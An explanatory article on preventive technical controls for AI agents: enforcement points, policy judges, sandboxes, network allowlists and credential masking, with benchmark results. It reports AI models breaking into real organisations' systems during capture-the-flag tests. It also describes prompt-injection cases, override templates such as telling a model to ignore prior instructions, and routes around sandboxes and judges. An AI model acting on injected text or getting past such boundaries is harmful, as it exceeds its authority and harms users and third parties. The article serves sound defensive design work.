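# Preventive technical controls on AI agents: constraints, contracts and provenance

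## What it means to stop an agent's action before it runs

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with other software, so that its output leads to actions such as sending a message, moving money, running code or changing a record. A preventive technical control is a mechanism that can stop such an action before it takes effect. Some controls, such as sandboxes (isolated environments for running programs), limit what the agent can reach. Others apply rules to each action, or check where the data and authority behind it came from. The need for these controls has grown with the number of things agents can do. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of them built to take actions.

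### The agent loop

A language model on its own produces only text. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, use the word harness for the software that turns this text into actions and turns the outcomes back into input for the model. One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. Request. A user gives the agent a task, for example to send a signed contract to Dana at a supplier.
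2. Proposed tool call. The model has descriptions of the available tools in its input. It writes a structured request that names a tool, here `send_email`, and fills in the arguments: a recipient, a subject, an attachment.
3. Execution. The harness runs the call with the credentials it holds, and the mail server sends the message.
4. Result. The tool returns something, such as a confirmation, a list of search hits or the text of a file, and the harness adds it to the model's input.
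5. Next proposal. The model writes another tool call or a final answer.

Preventive controls work between steps 2 and 3, when the action already exists as data that ordinary software can read but nothing outside the model has changed yet. Surapani and colleagues call this the tool invocation moment. They argue that each action should be authorised then, rather than covered by a broad credential granted when the agent starts, because four separate parties are now involved: the user who asked, the model that chose the action, the harness that holds the password and the service that receives the call. The mail server can check that the login is valid, but not whether anybody wanted this particular message sent.

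The component in the gap is called the enforcement point. Every tool call must pass through it. It applies a set of rules, called the policy, to allow the call, block it or hold it for a person to approve. A blocked call doesn't have to end the task, because the harness can return the refusal to the model as the call's result and continue the loop.

### Prevention, detection and recovery

Suppose an agent is asked to email a contract to Dana, but the address book lists two people with that name and the model fills in the address of the one who works for a competitor. A preventive control acts after the model proposes the email and before it is sent. The enforcement point compares the recipient with the addresses the company has approved for contracts, finds no match and blocks the call. Detection happens after the email is sent. A monitoring program reads the mail log, flags a contract that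 went to an unfamiliar domain and alerts someone, perhaps within seconds, but by then the competitor has the file. Recovery tries to undo or limit the damage, so the company asks the recipient to delete the message and changes any account details that the contract disclosed.

Blocking an action before it runs is most valuable when its effects would be hardest to undo. A deleted calendar entry can be recovered from a backup, but a leaked contract can't be made secret again. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), which tests small programmed checks on agents' tool calls, notes that a wrong write to a database can also leave the agent unable to finish its task correctly, whatever it does afterwards. Blocking that write therefore helps the agent complete its task as well as enforcing the policy.

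A preventive control can interrupt work by mistake, such as by blocking a legitimate contract from going out, whereas a false alarm from a monitor wastes only a few minutes of somebody's time. Deployers also have to write the rules in advance, so they can rely only on detection and recovery in situations that nobody foresaw.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a control

The easiest way to limit an agent is to write the limit into its system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer gives the model. An instruction such as "Send contracts only to approved addresses" describes a limit without enforcing it, because the harness will run a forbidden call the same way it runs a permitted one. *NOMOS* (2026), which presents a system for turning written policies into checks on tool calls, describes the prompt approach as delegating compliance to the model's reasoning. *From Alignment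 to Access Control* (2026) calls it a "Pretty Please" policy and recommends against relying on it wherever a hard mechanism is available.

Better wording does not remove the problem. The system prompt, the user's request and every tool result reach the model as text, and *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that a language model has no formal way to tell instructions from data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares this with SQL injection, in which text that an attacker types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before the user's text goes in. These queries rely on SQL's grammar, which separates commands from values. Natural language has no such grammar, so the paper concludes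 that the separation has to come from outside the model.

Training can make a model harder to fool, but attacks still succeed some of the time. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced. In tests with coding agents, attackers who adapted their text succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A newer model may well have lower rates, but the problem is that they rise with repeated attempts, and an attacker who can send one email can usually send a hundred. Code that compares a recipient with a fixed list gives the same answer on every attempt.

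Prompts are still useful alongside such code. According to *From Alignment to Access Control*, an instruction can help the model produce suitable plans. An agent that proposes fewer forbidden calls will be blocked less often.

### Mistakes and prompt injection

Bad tool calls have two causes. One is the agent's own error or overreach. Reid and colleagues list typical weaknesses of language models, such as fabricating answers, losing track of a task over long contexts and responding differently to small changes in wording. An agent overreaches when it goes beyond the request. For example, an agent asked to tidy a folder might delete files that merely looked redundant.

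Even a careful agent can break an organisation's policy if it lacks a relevant fact, such as an attribute of the recipient or something in the session history. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, study violations of this kind, in which the action is well formed, sanctioned by the user and sensible given what the agent can see. The tools in their test cases return ordinary business data with no policy markings. An enforcement point outside the model can catch such a violation only if it has access to the missing fact.

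The other cause is prompt injection, in which an agent treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. The text can arrive in the user's own message (direct injection) or in content that the agent fetches while it works, such as a web page, an email or a tool's reply (indirect injection). For example, the supplier's last message might contain a line saying that all contracts must also go to a second address. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a way around authorisation, a variant of the problem known in security as the confused deputy, where an intermediary uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. In the example, the attacker cannot send mail from the company's account, but the agent can, so the attacker tries to get the agent to send the contracts.

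An agent can make the same tool call because it confused one Dana with another or because an attacker injected an address. A check on the recipient blocks the call in either case, without having to recognise an attack. The cause matters more when estimating how safe the agent is, because accidents happen at some rate, whereas an attacker looks for calls the policy doesn't cover.

Some injections work without a forbidden tool call. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a hotel listing with hidden text that makes the agent recommend that hotel. The agent's output is wrong, but it called only the tools it should have, so a control on actions has nothing to block.

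### Principles from older computer security

Engineers faced a similar problem in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. It had to assume that a legitimate user might run a hostile program. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism must be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

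Anderson described a commercial machine of the time that did not meet these requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system suspended that confinement for most of its own work, including work it did on a user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because it and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

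The same questions apply to an agent. If it can send mail through shell commands, a check on the `send_email` tool is not always invoked. If it can edit the file that holds the policy, the check is not tamperproof. A second language model that judges the agent's tool calls is arguably not small enough to verify, which is one reason many designs use a short deterministic program instead.

Three years after Anderson, Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed eight design principles. Later work on agents leans on three of them in particular:

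- Least privilege: every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. An agent that summarises an inbox needs to read mail and has no need to send it.
- Complete mediation: the system must check every access to every object for authority. Permission for one email therefore doesn't carry over to the next, and a system that remembers an earlier decision has to update it when the authority changes.
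- Deny by default, which they call fail-safe defaults: the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. An error in a list of permissions tends to refuse something legitimate, and people notice quickly; an error in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through, and nobody may notice at all.

Saltzer and Schroeder also did not count a feature as protection if it only prevents mistakes. They wrote that such features may make an accidental breach unlikely, but that it would be wrong to claim they provide any security. An instruction in a prompt fits this description fairly well.

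The old model only partly applies to agents. Anderson's monitor checks what a given user may do. But an agent may try to send a file because of something on a stranger's web page, and a list of the user's rights won't reveal this when the user is honest and fully entitled to send the file.

### How researchers test the controls

Two numbers describe a control's performance. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that make the agent carry out the attacker's action. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes with the control on. The two must be read together, because an enforcement point that blocks every call has an attack success rate of zero but a utility close to zero.

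Much of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues. It simulates four settings: an office workspace (email, calendar and file storage), a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank. The first version has 97 user tasks, such as paying the bill in a text file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing each user task with each attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 pairs in the benchmark.

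In each case the benchmark plants the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly have written it, for example in the body of an email that the task requires the agent to read. After the run, a short program checks the simulated accounts to see whether the bill was paid and whether money went to the attacker. The benchmark uses a program rather than a language model as judge because a successful injection might hijack the model too. The three metrics are utility without attacks, utility under attack (the agent finishes the user's task without doing anything harmful) and the attack success rate.

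*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers more points of entry. Its attacks arrive through the user's prompt, tool responses, the agent's stored memory and the system prompt. The benchmark includes 400 tasks, more than 400 tools and ten scenarios, such as finance, e-commerce and autonomous driving, each with its own agent. Many of the attacks are crude. One template appends the attacker's instruction to the text, another first tells the model to ignore its previous instructions, and a third falsely states that the original task is already complete. The attacker can add tools to the agent's toolkit, and an attack counts as successful when the agent uses them.

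This definition affects how much a good score shows. In ASB, the attacker's tools are separate from the task's tools, so a rule that allows only the task's tools would stop the attack by construction. Such a rule is not always enough in AgentDojo. Paying a bill and robbing the account both require a tool that transfers money, so a rule has to check the recipient or the amount. Debenedetti and colleagues found that in 17% of their cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack.

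AgentDojo remains in wide use. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), for example, ran 13 models from six providers on the benchmark's four suites. *StepGuard* (2026), which places a guard model in front of tool execution, reports results on both AgentDojo and the newer, harder AgentDyn. AgentDyn's tasks are longer and require plans to change along the way. Some of its third-party instructions are also helpful, so a control that ignored all outside instructions would lose utility.

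A low attack success rate on any of these benchmarks shows resistance only to the attacks in that benchmark. Narisetty and colleagues describe twelve published defences that worked on or inside the model. The original papers reported attack success near zero for most of them, but when other researchers designed attacks against each defence, most of the twelve failed more than 90% of the time. Anderson had made a similar complaint about the "tiger teams" that tested computer systems by trying to break into them. Their successes exposed flaws, but if they ever failed, the system's security would be unknown.

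### What the enforcement point has to go on

An action constraint limits which tools, arguments or sequences of calls the policy allows. For example, it can restrict contracts to approved addresses. A contract, in the technical sense, is a machine-checkable statement of what must hold before, during and after the agent's work, such as that total spending never exceeds a budget. Provenance is a record of where a value, instruction, permission or tool came from. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses it to establish which messages, tool results and approvals influenced a proposed action. With such a record, the enforcement point can treat an address that the user typed differently from the same address in a stranger's email.

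## How prevention differs from risk classification

Risk classification assigns a system, task or action to a risk level. A label such as "high risk" doesn't stop anything until a person or program acts on it. The term covers three practices: legislators and organisations sort whole AI systems into tiers, software scores single actions as an agent proposes them, and trained models classify actions as harmful or not.

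| Practice | What goes in | What comes out | What has to act on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting systems into tiers | The system's purpose, data, tools and autonomy | A tier, usually set before deployment | The organisation's staff, or a regulator |
| Scoring an action | A proposed tool call, or just the type of tool | A level or category, such as "delete" | The enforcement point |
| Judging with a trained model | The action and the conversation around it | A verdict or severity level, often with a reason | A security team or the enforcement point |

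### Tiers for whole systems

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems largely by their purpose. It bans some practices, such as social scoring. It treats a system as high-risk if its purpose falls in a listed area, such as recruitment, credit checks or critical infrastructure, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift. Some other systems are subject to transparency rules, such as a requirement to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, and the rest face few obligations.

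These parts of the Act take effect at different times, on a schedule changed by a 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the first bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and the transparency duties since 2 August 2026. The high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 in the listed areas and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Those bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026).

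The European Commission's draft guidance on hiring tools considers how much a tool actually influences decisions. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) notes that a company can't necessarily avoid the high-risk label by having a manager sign off on each result. The label applies to the system and doesn't change between tool calls. An agent that screens job applicants would usually be high-risk both when it opens a CV and when it is about to reject 400 people.

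The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Engineers have to implement those duties in software, and a regulator can fine the provider if they don't. The software may include an enforcement point, but classifying a system as high-risk doesn't by itself create one.

The new ban on intimate images comes closer to prevention, because a system's legal status depends partly on its technical controls. According to the law firm William Fry, a provider can breach the ban by selling a system that foreseeably produces such images and lacks adequate safeguards against them. The firm suggests that a provider relying on its terms of use alone would struggle to show adequate safeguards.

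Organisations also have their own tiers. Stanford's guide for people who deploy agents, *Know Your Risks*, has low, moderate and high tiers. The tier depends on the data a system handles, its tools, its influence on decisions, its autonomy and whether people can reverse its actions. The owner of a low-risk system, such as a research chatbot, completes a checklist. A high-risk system needs human oversight, a data risk assessment, an annual review and a tested kill switch. Human oversight could include approving individual calls, but the other measures don't check calls, and a kill switch helps only after somebody has noticed a problem.

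Stanford separately recommends human approval for spending, deletions, external messages and several other kinds of action, regardless of the agent's tier.

### Scores for single actions

GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, which documents a beta feature of a software-development platform, keeps the label and the response apart. GitLab sorts its agents' tools into read, write and delete. A separate setting determines what happens when an agent wants to use one:

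- Always Allow: the tool runs without a prompt.
- Always Ask: the agent pauses while the user approves or rejects the action.
- Always Deny: the agent never sees the tool.

By default, read tools run without approval, while write and delete tools need it. An administrator can change the setting for a tool without changing its category, so the label "delete" can lead to any of the three responses.

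GitLab's categories describe tools rather than individual calls, so if one tool can delete both a scratch file and a year of records, both deletions get the same label. A finer score has to consider each call's arguments, such as the amount of a payment or the recipient of an email.

A refund shows how much depends on the response. Help Net Security's *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a customer with a $149 order tells a support agent to refund $10,000. Suppose that the agent proposes the refund and a scoring program marks the call as high risk. The company could have set up its enforcement point to respond in any of these ways:

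- Log entry. The enforcement point records the label and runs the call. A reviewer may find the entry the next morning, but the customer already has the money.
- Approval request. The enforcement point holds the call and shows a supervisor the order and the amount. Whether the money goes out depends on how carefully the supervisor reads them.
- Block. The enforcement point refuses the call and no money moves.

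In Google's demonstration, a gateway outside the model compares the call with a fixed transaction limit and blocks it. It doesn't need a risk label to do this. For Google's office software, the connection points for agents instead require the user's confirmation before an agent sends an email, changes who can see a file or makes bulk edits, according to Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026).

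Suppose the company had put the refund agent in its lowest tier because most refunds are under $50 and staff can correct mistakes. That might fairly describe the agent's usual work, but the tier doesn't limit the amount of a refund, so a single call can still pay out $10,000. The opposite mismatch is also common. An applicant-screening agent in the AI Act's high-risk tier makes many harmless calls, such as looking up when an interviewer is free, and blocking them all because of the tier would make the agent useless.

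*AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), a proposed method for planning agent deployments, treats an agent's risk score and its permissions as separate decisions. A separate "operating envelope" specifies the permitted actions, and the score does not automatically determine how independently the agent may act. Deployers can still use risk levels to choose controls.

### Models as judges

A language model can assess an action by reading what led up to it. Google's Agent Anomaly Detection does this after the agent has acted, according to Help Net Security's *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (2026). A lightweight statistical pass scans records of the agent's activity for unusual sessions, which a language model then examines in depth. In one example, a user asks an inventory agent for 100 items at a time, and the agent calls its listing tool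 repeatedly until it has fetched the whole catalogue. The calls may cause no errors and break no explicit policy, but the statistical pass flags the repetition and the model identifies it as systematic scraping. Google's security console then shows staff a finding with a severity level, an explanation and recommended actions, though the user may already have the whole catalogue by then.

Another Google product uses a model's verdict to block the call. As of November 2026, semantic governance policies were in Preview, meaning that Google had released them for customers to try before general availability. Google Cloud's documentation describes the process:

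1. The agent's model writes a response that contains a tool call.
2. Agent Gateway, the enforcement point, intercepts the response before it reaches the agent and looks up the rules for that agent.
3. The gateway sends the call, the rules and the chat history to a policy engine, where a language model judges the call. This judge also sees the user's current request and the list of available tools.
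4. If the verdict is ALLOW, the response continues to the agent unchanged. If the verdict is DENY, the engine replaces the tool call with a denial message, so the harness has no call to run.

The judge makes two checks, and a call must pass both. The intent check compares the call with what the user asked for. If the user asked for a calendar summary, for example, a call that sends an email fails. The other check compares the call with the organisation's rules, which administrators write in plain English and the judge reads as written. The intent check is on by default, so the engine can deny a call even when nobody has written any rules.

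Google's main example is an agent that works for a finance team. It has tools for finding and reading files on the shared drive, sending email and deleting drafts. Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* describes its single policy: until the earnings release, unreleased quarterly results may go only to addresses at example.com, "regardless of NDAs, urgency, or the requester's seniority". The judge reaches three verdicts:

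- It allows an email to the company's controller.
- It denies an email to an outside investor, with a copy to a personal Gmail account, because the email breaks the policy.
- It denies a deletion. The agent had read a planning document with hidden text telling it to delete the drafts in a folder called Forecasts. The user had not asked for this and no policy allowed it, so the call failed the intent check.

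Ordinary code could do part of this work, such as comparing a recipient's address with example.com. Detecting unreleased results in an email would be harder, especially if the agent has paraphrased the figures. The author of a fixed rule might have to block all outside email from this agent until the release, including harmless messages. Similarly, removing the delete tool would have stopped the hidden instruction from working, but the agent could then no longer delete drafts when the user wanted it to.

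### Where the judge can fail

Deepti Sehrawat, a Google software engineer quoted by Help Net Security, wrote that verdicts "may vary" because they come from a probabilistic language model. The engine might therefore allow a call one time and deny the same call another time. She recommended that customers review the verdicts in dry run mode before enforcing them and use the policies alongside other controls.

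The technical difference between classification and prevention can be small. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* describes a dry run mode in which the engine evaluates every tool call and logs a verdict, but lets all calls go ahead. Enforcement uses the same judge, rules and verdicts, and one line in the configuration determines whether a DENY verdict blocks the call or is only logged.

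Sehrawat also warned that the engine doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which a model sends piece by piece as it generates them. Many chat applications stream so that users don't have to wait for a complete answer. Google Cloud's troubleshooting advice is to turn streaming off, because a streamed call produces either no verdict or an error. According to the documentation, the gateway also sends traffic to the judge only if the web path of the model's API appears in the customer's configuration, so a call to an unlisted path gets no verdict. The customer is therefore partly responsible for meeting Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor always be invoked.

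The judge also depends on what the conversation contains. It can't enforce a rule about the earnings release without the date, and Sehrawat advised customers to put such facts in the agent's system instructions. Wu and Gong studied this problem of missing facts in agents, and a judge with the same information as the agent can make the same mistake.

False statements may be harder to deal with than missing ones. Google Cloud's guidance on writing rules gives the example of an agent that may not start a marketing campaign without a manager's explicit approval. The judge blocks the campaign when the chat history contains no approval, but allows it after the user writes that a named vice-president has approved the $50,000 budget. The judge doesn't check with the vice-president, so an employee who lied could get the same verdict. A program that looked up the approval in a separate system, where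 only managers could enter one, would not rely on the employee's word.

An attacker may also write text to manipulate the judge. Narisetty and colleagues note that a guardrail model that screens for injections can itself be injected. Published injection detectors have failed against attackers who adapted to them. Most of that evidence concerns tools that look for malicious text. Judging a proposed action against a user's request is a somewhat different task, so the evidence is a reason for caution about Google's product but doesn't show how vulnerable it is.

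### Fixed rules and judges compared

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time. If the rule caps a refund at the value of the order, it allows a refund of $149 and blocks one of $10,000, however persuasive the customer is. Engineers can test the rule before deployment and work out what it will do with amounts they never tried. But the rule covers only what its author foresaw. The cap would allow a $149 refund to a customer who mentions in the chat that she is keeping the goods, unless the author also required a record of the return.

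A judge that reads the chat could notice the customer's remark. It can also apply a rule to situations its author never listed, and an administrator can change the rule by editing a sentence instead of releasing new code. These advantages matter for policies about meaning, such as what counts as unreleased results. However, the judge's verdict may vary, and each check requires an extra model call. A sample log entry in Google Cloud's documentation records 1,859 tokens, the units of text that a model processes, for judging one refund.

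A language-model judge is hardest to justify when the policy is already precise. Google Cloud advises against rules such as "Make sure not to create servers that are too expensive", because a language model does better with hard numbers. Its suggested rules limit account credits to $50 and server time to 72 hours. Ordinary code can enforce those limits exactly, without the judge's cost or variable results. Code could also enforce the $75 refund limit in another of Google's examples, where the judge rejects an $89 refund.

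Opinions differ on whether a model should be the gate. Narisetty and colleagues compare seven research systems, of which six make the final decision with deterministic code and one uses a mixture. They conclude that the field has learned not to use a model as the gate. Cuneo and colleagues are more permissive and count guardrails among the useful controls. Because detection may be imperfect, however, they recommend enforcing important prohibitions independently of the agent's interpretation where feasible. Google takes a similar position in its Cloud documentation, which describes access permissions, rate limits and network security as "essential" alongside the judge.

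*Policy-Aware Generative AI for Safe, Auditable Data Access Governance* (Al Mandalawi, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines the two approaches for requests to use company data. The system applies hard policy gates early and denies by default, while a language model interprets each request against written policies and descriptions of the data. The system can approve a request, deny it or approve it with conditions. In a design where a call must pass both fixed rules and a model judge, the judge's mistaken approvals can let through only what the rules already permit, but its mistaken denials can still block legitimate work.

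## The point where actions are checked, and isolation around the agent

Fixed rules and model judges both have to run at a point in the software where they can stop a call. That point determines what information they have and whether the agent can get around them. Code is especially hard to check, because one permitted command can start a program that does many things that were never checked. Deployers therefore also isolate the agent to limit what such programs can reach.

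### One call from the model to the log

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) presents a harness that separates the model's proposals from their execution. In a design of this kind, an email to Dana goes through five stages:

1. Proposal. The harness decodes the arguments of the model's `send_email` call, looks up the tool and gives the call an identifier.
2. Decision. The enforcement point applies the policy to the call.
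3. Credential. The harness attaches the mail account's password or token to the allowed call. The model doesn't need to have it in its input.
4. Tool. The mail server sends the message, and the harness removes sensitive details from the result before the model receives it.
5. Log. The harness records the decision, the start of the call and its outcome under the same identifier. A denied call leaves a record too.

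In the decision stage, Agentao first denies anything that its built-in safety checks rule out, and then any call that would change something while the agent is in read-only mode. It then applies, in order, the prohibitions for the current task, the rules of the application that hosts the agent and the defaults for the agent's mode. The first match decides, so a general permission can't override a prohibition for one task. If no rule matches, the call runs unless the tool requires confirmation. This is more permissive than denying by default, although Agentao does reject unknown tools and malformed calls.

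The agent must not be able to change the enforcement point, the policy or the log, or to read the stored credentials. This takes care with a coding agent, because its job is to edit files and its own settings are files. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stops sandboxed commands from writing to its settings files, even in folders where they can otherwise write. According to Anthropic's documentation, a command that could edit those files could grant itself permissions. A project that the user downloads can also contain settings. Before version 2.1.285, a project's settings could restore the agent's option to retry failed commands outside the sandbox after the user had turned that option off.

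An attacker who controls the agent has a reason to erase the log. Surapani and colleagues describe one protection, hash chaining, in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one so that later changes can be detected.

The policy service may also be down when a call arrives. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) describes an agent that approves product reviews for publication. If its gateway can't reach the policy service, the review stays pending, which engineers call failing closed. Claude Code's sandbox does the opposite by default. If a required package is missing and the sandbox can't start, commands run outside the sandbox, though an administrator can make the program exit instead.

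### Where the check can sit

Surapani and colleagues compare six placements for an enforcement point, which the table combines into four.

| Placement | Information it has | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's framework | The proposed call and, in some designs, the user's request and earlier steps | Calls that reach a tool by another route |
| In a gateway before the tools | The tool, its arguments and the caller's token | The user's task, and any untrusted text that influenced the call |
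| In the operating system | The files, processes and network connections that a program uses | The purpose of the action |
| In the service that receives the call | The account, the operation and the data it affects | Who asked the agent to act, and why |

In their example, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary information to an outside address, and the assistant proposes an email to that address.

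A guard in the agent's framework can block the email because the user asked only for a summary and the address came from an invitation. The guard needs a record of where the address came from, and it has to receive the call, which it won't if a sub-agent (a second agent that the first one started) uses the email tool directly. A check built into the email tool would catch that call and could allow only internal recipients, but it couldn't distinguish this email from an external email the user had requested.

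A gateway in front of the mail service receives a request with a valid token to send email to an outside address. Unless the token also carries details of the task, the gateway must either reject all outside email or let this message through. The mail service can reject calls that bypass the agent's framework, but it can often identify only the account making the call.

This is a constructed example rather than a test, but the differences follow from the data each component receives. Checks close to the model have more context but are easier to bypass than checks close to the mail server or database, so Surapani and colleagues recommend using several layers.

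Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for running agents in Amazon's cloud, has a strong check of the second type. According to Surapani and colleagues, every call goes through Amazon's access-management system, which can refuse it. However, the permissions belong to the agent's role and don't identify the task or the person who requested it.

### What a sandbox allows by default

A sandbox applies while a program is running. If the program tries to write to a forbidden file, the operating system blocks the write, regardless of which command started the program or what the model intended.

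As of October 2026, Claude Code's sandbox is off until somebody turns it on. Anthropic's documentation gives the following defaults for shell commands, the typed commands that control a computer, and for the processes they start:

- Writing: commands can write to the current working folder and its subfolders, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. The settings files and some other sensitive files in those folders stay protected.
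- Reading: commands can read the whole computer except for certain denied folders. This includes files that contain passwords and keys, unless the user blocks them.
- Network: the list of allowed domains starts empty. When a command needs a new domain, Claude Code normally asks the user. In auto mode, a classifier model reviews the request instead. In the mode that bypasses permission prompts, the connection goes through unless the user or an administrator has locked the list.

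Sandboxed commands run without individual approval by default because the sandbox is expected to contain their effects. Since these commands can read so much, keeping the user's secrets on the computer depends mainly on the network limits.

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The built-in tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, so hiding a file from sandboxed commands doesn't hide it from the Read tool. Local MCP servers, which connect the agent to other tools, run with the user's full access. On Windows, commands run without a sandbox unless the user runs Claude Code inside a Linux environment.

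If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may also retry it outside. In manual mode the user has to approve the retry, unless a rule already allows the command. Docker, a widely used tool for packaging software, doesn't work in the sandbox, and neither do most database drivers that need a network connection. Users who need these tools can exclude particular commands from the sandbox, and those commands then run with the user's full access.

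OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has stricter default settings. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the local version runs in a sandbox with network access off and writing limited to the active workspace. The agent must ask before it edits files elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network.

Deployers can also put the whole agent inside a boundary. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes options from a sandbox for each command to a separate virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends isolated machines, with separate environments for users who must not share data. A boundary around the whole agent covers the file tools and local MCP servers that Claude Code's command sandbox leaves out.

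### Default-deny network access

A network allowlist names the destinations that a program may reach and blocks all others. On Linux, Claude Code runs each sandboxed command without a direct connection to the network. The command can reach the network only through a proxy, a relay program that runs outside the sandbox and checks each destination's name against the list. A program that doesn't use the proxy can't connect, even to an allowed destination.

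Stolen data can still leave through an allowed destination. Anthropic gives github.com as an example of a domain that is too broad. The company deploying the agent may keep its code there, but an attacker can open an account on the same site. The proxy also relies on the destination name that the program supplies and doesn't decrypt the traffic by default, so code in the sandbox may be able to name an allowed site while connecting to another. Anthropic advises users who need stronger protection to install a proxy that inspects the traffic.

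A strict list of allowed sites interrupts work whenever an agent needs one that nobody anticipated. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks those it doesn't want the agent to reach and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. This keeps routine work moving, but the protection depends partly on whoever approves the unfamiliar sites.

A sandbox needs both file limits and network limits. Anthropic notes that without network limits, an agent under an attacker's control could send out the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers. The agent could also get around network limits if there were no file limits, by tampering with a program that later runs outside the sandbox.

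### Credentials the agent uses without holding

An agent that can read a password can leak it. Claude Code's masking feature addresses this by giving a sandboxed command a placeholder instead of a real credential, such as the user's GitHub token. When the command sends a request to GitHub, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token. An attacker who obtained the placeholder couldn't use it to log in from another computer.

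Users have to list each credential they want masked, because Claude Code has no built-in list of files and variables to protect. They should also list the sites that may receive each credential, since the proxy will otherwise insert the real value in requests to any allowed domain. To insert it, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, which requires a setting that Anthropic describes as experimental. If that setting is off, the server receives the placeholder and the login fails, but the credential isn't exposed. If a user writes a pattern to find the secret in a file and the pattern matches nothing, however, commands on Linux can by default read the real file.

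According to OpenAI, the cloud version of Codex can use credentials and the network to install software during a setup phase, then deletes the credentials before the agent starts. The agent works offline unless the user enables internet access. This suits a task that needs a password only to download its materials, but not one that has to log in to a service later.

Neither method limits what the agent can do with access it still has. If the GitHub token permits deleting a repository, the agent can delete one through the proxy without seeing the token. To prevent this, the deployer has to issue a token with fewer permissions or check the call.

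### Why isolation and call rules need each other

Suppose a policy allows a coding agent to run `npm test`, which runs a project's tests. The tests are files in the working folder, so the agent can rewrite them to delete data or upload the customer list, then run `npm test`. A rule that checks only the command will still allow it. A sandbox limits which files the tests can delete and blocks the upload unless the destination is on the allowlist.

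A sandbox doesn't stop an agent from emailing a contract to the wrong person through a permitted mail tool, because the operating system handles the same kind of connection whether the message goes to the supplier or to a competitor. Similarly, Surapani and colleagues say that a sandbox may stop a command that would erase a disk but can't determine whether the user's task authorises an email. They rate sandboxing as fully meeting their requirement for control over the host computer, but as contributing nothing to their other six requirements, such as tracing an action to a person.

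A deployer can combine isolation with action checks by letting the agent run any code in a sandbox with no network access, while a mail tool outside the sandbox checks every recipient. Code the agent writes can then send mail only through the tool, so the check is always invoked, as Anderson required.

### Test environments with a missing boundary

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. It had started looking for such cases after OpenAI's models reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during OpenAI's testing. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found three incidents. They involved the test environment of Irregular, a company that runs evaluations for Anthropic.

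The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. Tarre reports in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (2026) that the incidents occurred in six runs. The models' instructions described a simulated environment without internet access, but it was connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

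The exercises couldn't prohibit hacking, because breaking into a system was the assigned task. Keeping the attacks on practice systems therefore depended on the network boundary, which written instructions couldn't replace. Six runs out of 141,006 is a small share, but that figure covers only break-ins, not every environment left open, so it doesn't show how often the isolation was faulty.

An ordinary setting can create a similar gap on a developer's computer. Anthropic warns that letting sandboxed commands use Docker's control socket, which programs use to send Docker instructions, effectively gives those commands access to the whole machine. The sandbox would still be on, and the user might see no sign of a problem.

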